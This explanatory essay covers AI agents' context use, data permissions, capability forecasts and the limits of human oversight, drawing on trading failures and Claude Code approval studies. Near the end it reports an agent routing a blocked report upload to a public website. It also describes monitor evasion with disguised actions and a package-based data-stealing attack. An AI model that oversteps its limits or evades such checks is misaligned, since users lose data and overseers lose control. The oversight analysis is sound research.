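Even a high score can be too low for work that depends on many details. If a legal question requires ten items from a very long file, and each score is the independent chance of finding any one of them, Astra would find all ten 69% of the time (0.963¹⁰) and Sol only 5% of the time (0.738¹⁰). Retrieval is also among the simplest tasks involving a long text. Noticing that a clause on page 40 contradicts one on page 900 is harder, because the model has to compare two passages that nobody told it to look for.

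Agents can avoid some of these problems by keeping less in their context. When Opus 5 scored 90.8% on BrowseComp, its program summarised the earlier work whenever the context reached 200,000 tokens. But a summary can leave out something that matters later, such as why a fix failed. To deal with this, OpenAI's coding tool Codex has an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier context. An agent with good notes and a good search tool may therefore need only a modest context window.

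### Permission to open private data

An agent's access to private data, such as a mailbox, depends on permission, however good the agent is at searching. Two personal agents launched in September 2026 illustrate this. Meta's Muse can send emails, book appointments and order groceries. OpenAI's Dots keep working between conversations, and each has its own computer and browser.

OpenAI says a dot can connect to "over 4,000 apps" (quoted in Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). But a dot whose user has connected only a calendar can't read that person's email. Users also choose what a dot may do without asking (OpenAI, 2026, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*).

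Permission to read is separate from permission to act. While its user is busy, a dot looks through the connected apps with read-only tools. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved.

An approval can give an agent more access than the user intends. Since 2 December, dots have been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords if the user agrees. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) says the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. If a site keeps people signed in for 14 days and the task takes ten minutes, the access lasts about 2,000 times as long as the task.

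Both companies try to keep passwords away from the model. OpenAI says the model doesn't see passwords stored in the password manager 1Password, and Mark Zuckerberg says Muse can't read the passwords and credit cards in its "secure credential store". But an agent that has signed in to an account may still be able to read whatever its user could.

A user's permission isn't always enough to give an agent access to information. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon denied Muse access to its website and told Muse users that "unauthorized AI" violated its terms. Muse's abilities hadn't changed, and its users could still shop on the site themselves. Employers can also control whether their staff have access to an agent. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* states that dots would become available by default in eligible company workspaces on 18 November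 unless an administrator opted out. A change to a default setting can therefore give many employees an agent overnight, without any change to the model.

Someone who takes control of an agent may gain access to whatever the agent can reach. The security researcher Patrick Wardle advises people not to install Muse because attackers could use its access to hijack a user's "digital life". Web pages can contain hidden instructions meant for agents, and OpenAI says its protections reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

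### Counting what an agent may open

Three counts can measure an agent's access to private data: the accounts it can reach, the records it can read in them, and the actions it may take. The last count should separate actions that need approval from those that don't. Here is an invented example for one person's agent.

| Account | Readable records | Actions without approval | Actions after approval |
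|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 40,000 messages | Sort, draft | Send |
| Calendar | 3,000 events | Add, move | Invite others |
| Bank | 2,000 transactions | None | None |
| Online shop | 150 orders | None | Buy, return |

The agent can reach four accounts and 45,150 records, and it may take eight kinds of action, four of them only after approval. Because the software defines these permissions, two people who followed the same counting rules should get the same numbers. These counts are therefore much more repeatable than ank's count of freedoms.

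The totals for readable records and available actions still need careful interpretation. Disconnecting the email account would remove 89% of the records the agent can read but would not change its ability to spend money. "Send" counts as one action whether the message is a thank-you note or a resignation. It would help to record, for each action, the largest payment it could make or the largest number of people it could affect, whether anyone can undo it, and how long an approval lasts.

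A human assistant with the same logins would have access to just as much information but would read far less of it. If the average email has 200 words, the mailbox contains 8 million words, which would take a person 560 hours, or 14 working weeks, to read. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the mailbox is 10.7 million tokens, which would cost about $85 to read at the standard input price if the program splits it into requests of under 272,000 tokens. People often give an assistant access to a whole mailbox on the understanding that nobody will read all of it, but they can't assume that with an agent.

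These counts leave out what people know but haven't written down. An experienced employee may know which client always pays late, or why the last attempt to change suppliers failed. The Decoder notes that knowledge inside companies is usually spread across people and systems, and an agent's permissions cover only the systems. An agent can ask a colleague, but it has to realise there is something to ask about.

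People can also observe things directly. A nurse can see that a patient looks worse than the chart indicates, and a mechanic can hear a worn bearing before anyone logs a fault. Cameras and microphones will give agents some of this information. Meta said in September that it would bring Muse to its smart glasses, but what an agent can observe through them still depends on where the wearer goes and looks.

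To estimate how much its records leave out, an employer could collect 100 questions that came up in a job over a month, along with the answers staff gave, and check how many of those answers appear in records the agent is allowed to open. If only 70 do, the agent would have to answer the other 30 by asking someone, observing something new or guessing, however well it searches.

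## Forecasts of when agents overtake people, and how they have fared

Agents overtake people at different times on different measures. Language models have written faster than typists for years, and by spring 2025 agents were better than people at finding obscure facts on the web. However, the models that Epoch tested still fall short of what Epoch expects from an employee.

### Calculating a crossover date

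If the agents' level doubles at a steady rate and the human level stays the same, then

time to crossover = T × log₂(H / A)

where T is the doubling time, H is the human level and A is the agents' current level. Take the November time horizon of 27 hours, which Kinniment and colleagues found to be doubling every 3.6 months, and use a working month of 167 hours as the human level. Agents then need log₂(167 / 27), or 2.63, more doublings, which take

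3.6 × 2.63 ≈ 9.5 months.

That would be September 2027. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take about 18 months, until roughly June 2028.

Both dates are for a 50% chance of success. For an 80% chance, the current horizon is about 5.4 hours, so reaching a month takes 2.3 more doublings than at 50%, which moves the faster date back to May 2028. Errors in the human times matter less than errors in the doubling time, which lengthen or shorten the whole wait in proportion. If the human times were all wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date would move by only about four months.

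The doubling time is also the least safe assumption. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that many people expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because an agent that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should manage several months too. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each one after it took 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together would take no more than 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite within three years. Yet the month-long horizon would arrive after 8.7 months instead of 9.5, a difference too small to detect in METR's data. Growth could also slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, which would delay progress unless AI made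 up the difference.

Time horizons may also stop being a useful measure once they are long. Cotra points out that several people can usefully share a month-long project, though not an hour of debugging, and that the project may be just a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

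### Forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Her median was above the trend because growth seemed to have sped up.

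By March Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours. She no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that their time horizon would exceed 100 hours.

The January forecast was probably too low for the tasks it was about. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on those tasks in February, and doubling every 3.6 months would take that to about 90 hours by the end of December, close to Cotra's March guess. METR had switched to harder tasks by November, so that month's 27 hours supports the January forecast less than it seems to. The March guess can't be scored because the old tasks became too easy, and Cotra had warned that METR might struggle to make enough similar ones.

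Other forecasters also expected slower progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared dated forecasts, including several of his own, with the results.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
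| Most forecasters: an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers: AI solves a major open maths problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated the speed of AI progress more than any other group. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

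The technical forecasts in the table are mostly about mathematics and programming, so forecasts about messier work may have been more accurate. Some cautious forecasts could still prove right. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged it unlikely that agents would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, and the steady trend doesn't reach that level until May 2028.

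### AI 2027 and its authors' later dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might become superhuman. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, although their median dates were somewhat later. *AI 2027* projected a million copies of an AI thinking 50 times as fast as people, assuming that the leading company would have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If 6% of them ran the copies, each copy would have about one H100-equivalent and would think at 500 words a second.

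The projected number of copies looks reasonable. The project would use roughly 1% of the world's computing power, and 1% of Li and Bye's estimate for the leading models is between 0.3 million and 2 million agents. The projected speed is harder to reach. Epoch's usual assumption of 35 tokens a second is about 26 words a second, a nineteenth of the projected 500, and running each session faster generally means that fewer can run at once. *AI 2027* relied on more efficient algorithms and specialised chips to reach both the speed and the number of copies. Nobody can check either projection for another year.

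The scenario's earlier predictions are easier to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that its quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75%. By August, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, put the pace at 70 to 90%. Accuracy varied widely between predictions. The leading company's annualised revenue in September was about $65 billion, compared with the predicted $38 billion, but China hadn't merged its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted it would.

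The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. They gave faster growth in time horizons as one reason. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

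In August the group gave more weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It isn't clear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, while the required uplift is easier to estimate. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simplest version of the method extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder:

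5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. Here the starting value matters a great deal. The low end of a METR study, 1.04, would move the date to spring 2030, while a survey of Anthropic's staff, who reported a fourfold speedup, would move it to September 2027.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November the group moved its dates forward again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified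 tasks, though they wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos, a reading that Anthropic's public models alone would allow.

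METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

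Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR disclosed this and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, and it had access that no outside critic has had. Still, the published scores are better evidence that progress has sped up than that AI caused the speedup.

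### From faster progress to earlier dates

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If each normally contributes half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight,

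rate of discovery ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute),

so tripling the rate takes nine times the labour if experiment compute stays on trend. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of 12 in informal polls. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

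Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now focus on the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their methods give these dates for it:

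| What the method extrapolates | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All of the group's forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work.

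The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several rely on data from Anthropic, so a mistake in those data would affect all of them. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, though modest delays might not change them much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's forecasting model to test a rule that makes companies wait before using a new AI model for research. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by only 37 days, because research continued with the previous AI model.

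Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress but thinks the new dates are slightly too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### The case for later dates

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts how much of the acceleration was due to AI, after initially endorsing METR's findings. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Under Cotra's formula, tripling discovery would take nine times the old level of labour, but only 4.5 times if experiment compute were twice as high as expected.

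Tom Davidson (2026) replies to a stronger version of this argument, which holds that faster research labour achieves little unless experiment compute also speeds up. In *Updates from METR report*, he argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled progress, which rules that version out, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. His reply assumes that only labour has sped up, which Tadepalli disputes. Figures for Anthropic's experiment compute would do much to settle the disagreement.

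Tadepalli also distrusts the staff's reported speedup of 12, which comes from emoji reactions in Slack polls. Even a speedup of seven would imply that Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. This follows if a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, since a team must then be 49 times as large to work seven times as fast. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speedup of only

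√(1 / 0.6) ≈ 1.3.

Tadepalli calculates that this would make overall progress just 10 to 12% faster. He acknowledges that the true effect is probably larger. OpenAI's researchers were also choosing between its newest models and the older GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out any help GPT-5.2 already gave.

Tadepalli also argues that if AI's help with research were decisive, the companies with the best internal models should be pulling ahead of their competitors, yet Google DeepMind has recently caught up on public benchmarks.

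Even a Superhuman AI Researcher might lack the judgment or data needed for other work. Tadepalli notes that METR studied only AI research, so its results can't show whether skill there carries over to every other field. The evidence on judgment is mixed. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead cited preliminary results in which Opus 5 matched human experts' judgment about research on tasks with checkable answers. Models still did worse than people on METR's philosophical arguments, which are harder to check.

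Slow adoption affects some crossover dates more than others. Todd expected most of the economy to carry on "pretty much as normal for a while", and so far it has. But AI companies can use their own models as soon as the models work, so slow adoption elsewhere needn't delay the automation of AI research. It would mainly delay when agents do most of the work in hospitals, courts and ordinary offices.

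Physical work sets a limit of its own. Suppose that thinking takes up 80% of a project and physical work the other 20%. If agents did the thinking 50 times as fast, as *AI 2027* projects, the whole project would go only

1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 50) ≈ 4.6 times as fast.

A medical trial that follows patients for two years would still take two years, however many copies of an AI analysed the results. Lifland shortened his forecast of how long the path to superintelligence will take because he expects AI to speed up some physical work too, including the design and production of chips. How much this helps depends on how quickly companies can build the factories and machines.

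## Whether people can supervise systems faster than themselves

If agents come to think 50 times as fast as people, nobody will be able to follow their work as it happens. Years ago, stock trading became too fast for people to follow. Computer programs made 92% of US share trades by volume in 2019, according to a figure cited in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025). Most of these programs follow fixed rules and aren't AI agents, but exchanges and regulators have still had to find ways to control machines that act before anyone can stop them. Two of the failures during that effort are unusually well documented.

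### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) presents the findings of a joint investigation by its staff and the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A mutual fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly, bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though there were few other buyers.

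*The Flash Crash*, a study of trade-by-trade records, concludes that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash, because they traded the same way as they had on the three days before. They do seem to have made the fall steeper.

At the worst moment, the futures fell 12.75 points in half a second, with the last 6 points lost in five thousandths of a second. An automatic control at CME, the exchange where they trade, then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices recovered after trading resumed. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME had an interest in praising its own system, but the timing supports its account. Five seconds is too short for a manager to work out what is going wrong, but nobody had to because the exchange had chosen the trigger in advance.

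The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling, and some sold for a penny because the only remaining offers to buy were placeholders that their owners had never expected to use. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a software failure on the morning of 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders but missed the eighth, which still held a disused function. The function split each customer's order into smaller ones, and an earlier change had disabled the count that made it stop once the order was filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders,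 Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the disused function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring tool raised no alarm and didn't display the account's limit. They couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too.

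A simple formula describes what a delay like this costs:

harm before a stop = rate of harm × reaction time

Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, though the final loss depended on the prices at which it got rid of the shares. A person can notice a signal and press a button in about a second, so human reflexes accounted for almost none of the loss. Knight took 45 minutes to respond because its staff had to find the cause and choose a remedy while the orders kept going out, and one of their remedies was wrong.

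Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account, but no automatic control enforced it. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, so at the average pace it passed the limit in less than a second. Stopping at $2 million might have interrupted normal business, but an automatic cutoff a hundred times higher, at $200 million, would still have stopped the trading after 81 seconds. At the same loss per dollar, Knight would have lost about $14 million.

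### Price jumps too brief for people

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched share prices for sudden jumps that ended before a person could respond (*Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, 2013). An earlier version of the paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), defines a jump as at least ten price moves in the same direction, totalling more than 0.8%, in under 1.5 seconds. The researchers found 18,520 of them between 2006 and 2011, roughly 12 to 15 per trading day across the market.

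Johnson and colleagues take their human baseline from studies of reaction times. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need about a second to notice a signal and act on it. Price jumps lasting 0.1 to 0.2 seconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 0.9 to 1 second. The sizes of jumps longer than a second followed the same statistical pattern as ordinary price movements, but the pattern broke down once the researchers included shorter jumps. They infer that people drop out of the market at these speeds and programs trade only with other programs. In their model, very fast programs have to be simple, so many end up with the same strategy and trade in the same direction. Many instances of one AI model could plausibly do the same.

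Henrichs and colleagues attribute this kind of jump less to machines. They counted 526 in 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines had 444 of the 2021 jumps on one day, when investors who had bet against the stock rushed to buy it because they had to cover their losses. Even without that day, the number nearly doubled.

The price jumps clustered just after the main trading session opened and just after it closed, when traders cancel many of their orders. With few orders left to trade against, one large order can move the price a long way, whether a person or a machine placed it. In 2007 and 2008, 60% of the jumps were each triggered by a single large order. So an event that is too fast for people to react to wasn't necessarily caused by machines.

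### Controls that don't wait for a person

Regulators and exchanges responded to these failures mostly with automatic controls. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. A broker's systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit, and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. Firms had to comply from July 2011, so the rule was in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that its controls satisfied the rule, but they hadn't considered what would happen if the system that sent orders malfunctioned.

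Price bands stop shares in most large US companies from trading more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A jump of 0.8% is well within the band, so this control doesn't prevent the events that Johnson and colleagues counted.

All US share trading normally halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 drops 7% or 13% below the previous day's close, and ends for the day at 20%. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020) lists rules under which other markets, including a futures exchange, stop at the same time. This closes the gap that let shares keep falling in 2010 while futures were paused. The halts took effect four times in March 2020, and in July 2021 the New York Stock Exchange asked to make its trial version of the rules permanent,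 as the SEC's *Notice of Filing* (2021) records.

CME still pauses trading when a price moves too far in too short a time, a control it now calls *Velocity Logic*. Some exchanges also offer an off switch that cancels all of a firm's open orders and blocks new ones, but a person or program has to decide to use it, and any delay in that decision delays the shutdown. The SEC found that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system and had none.

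It is hard to measure how much these controls help, because nobody can observe what would have happened without a halt. CME's futures market paused several times for 10 seconds in December 2018. investingLive's *Statement from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange on the ES drop* reports the exchange's claim that the pauses prevented harder falls, but CME didn't show that they did. The recovery after the five-second pause in 2010 is better evidence, though it is one case. The very short jumps became more common after the price bands came in.

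### Approving what coding agents do

Coding agents raise the same problem, though they work more slowly. They can edit files, run commands and change live systems, and until recently they usually asked for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in its coding agent, Claude Code.

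The median run, measured from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest runs were getting longer. In late September 2025, one run in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

As people gained experience, they approved fewer individual actions and interrupted Claude more often. Newer users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of runs to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Some interruptions also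 weren't safety checks, since 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Of these actions, 80% appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% looked like actions that couldn't be reversed, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and tended to classify some as involving a person when none was involved. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

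Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. The agent took about 10 actions per instruction on average, and sometimes over 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

In August, Anthropic stopped making step-by-step approval the default for most of its subscribers. Another model now checks each action and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users had been approving 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. To investigate, Anthropic paid an outside company to give 1,053 professional testers a coding job and, partway through, replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused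 it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. If a person had approved every action that the check let through, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have checked commands less carefully than a programmer would when a mistake could destroy a company's database. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic reports that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users who chose the automated check may have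 been doing different work.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of approving requests, but points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would like independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and describes an attack that might defeat any such check. Instructions in a software package could direct the agent to fetch some files before running the package's tests, and the program that fetches them could steal the user's data. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do damage.

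People seem to pay more attention to bigger questions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in at important milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. But even selective supervision takes effort. Most of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found supervising agents demanding even when their workload fell, and the study recommends that managers count supervision as work.

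### How many reviewers a fleet needs

The number of people needed to review a fleet of agents is

reviewers = agents × actions per hour × share flagged × hours per review

Take 1,000 agents that each carry out 60 actions an hour, with a monitor that flags 2% of the actions and reviews that take 3 minutes, or 0.05 hours:

1,000 × 60 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 60 people

All 60 reviewers would have to work continuously. Flagged actions don't arrive at an even rate, so a queue would build up unless the company had spare reviewers. If the agents run day and night, each post needs 4.2 full-time employees, or 252 in total. The agents in the freelancer study took about 3 actions a minute, and at that pace the same fleet would occupy 180 reviewers at a time.

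What people choose to review makes the most difference. The last row uses the share of actions that looked irreversible in Anthropic's data.

| What people review | Reviews per hour | Reviewers at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| The 2% that a monitor flags | 1,200 | 60 |
| A random 1% | 600 | 30 |
| Irreversible actions only (0.8%) | 480 | 24 |

If every agent worked ten times as fast, each number would be ten times as large. A company could keep the number of reviewers at 60 only if the monitor flagged 0.2% of actions instead of 2%.

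Reviews also slow the agents down. An agent that takes 60 actions an hour and stops for a 3-minute review after every 50 actions spends about 6% of its time waiting, even if a reviewer is always free. An agent that works ten times as fast stops after every 5 minutes of work and waits 38% of the time. At 50 times the speed, it waits 75% of the time. A company therefore gains more by dropping the reviews as its agents become faster.

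The formula assumes that reviewers notice what is wrong. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, or six an hour across the fleet, and the monitor flags 89% of them. Reviewers then see about one harmful action for every 225 they look at. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, the 60 reviewers would stop fewer than one of the six. A company could measure how often its reviewers catch harmful actions by adding harmless imitations of dangerous requests to the queue, as the outside company did in the experiment.

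### Does speed defeat oversight?

Some argue that people can't supervise systems with superhuman speed and scale in real time, so society should keep them slow or restrict their freedom to act. ank proposes an extreme version, in which agents are kept as slow as possible. Anthropic cites a 2025 paper in which Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 14 experts on security and AI, adds that supervision weakens even when speed isn't a problem. As agents prove useful, people check their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

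The opposing position is that people can keep control without matching an agent's speed. They can set limits beforehand, review a sample of actions, make mistakes reversible and leave constant monitoring to automated systems. Anthropic argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, because such a rule would make its products less attractive, but independent researchers recommend similar measures. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether, with checkpoints from which developers can undo mistakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers already begin overseeing an agent while configuring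 it and planning its work.

The trading cases support the pessimists about live human supervision. Knight's senior staff were watching the account as the position grew, but that didn't help. Anthropic's experiment also supports their view, since even people who had time to read a dangerous command usually approved it.

People have given up control over what happens within a second, but automatic limits can still give them some control over the size of the result. In 2010, an automatic pause interrupted a price fall that was too fast for people to manage. At Knight, a limit connected to the order system would have stopped most of the damage within seconds or minutes. Very short price jumps still happen, but a price band caps the size of each one.

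Trading is easier to supervise than most of what AI agents do. A program can compare a price or a position with a limit almost instantly, but no single number measures the harm in deleting a file or publishing a document, so a monitor has to judge the action in context and can be wrong. Trading programs also don't normally look for a way around a limit, whereas an agent may do so just to finish its task. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. An automated check blocked the attempt.

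When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the improved check with deliberately disguised harmful actions, 7% got through. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance, at least one of 20 would succeed 77% of the time. Limiting the attempts to three would cut that chance to 20%, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. But the person who then takes over may be one of those who approve nearly everything.

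Random sampling works well against faults that repeat. If people review 1% of actions and always recognise a bad one, the chance of catching a fault that has occurred k times is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

If reviewers check a random 1% of a system's actions, the chance that their sample includes a repeated error at least once reaches 95% after about 300 occurrences. Knight's system made that many trades in a fifth of a second, so a person or program checking the sample immediately would have found the problem almost at once. A single disastrous action has only a 1% chance of appearing in the sample, and the damage is done by the time someone reviews it.

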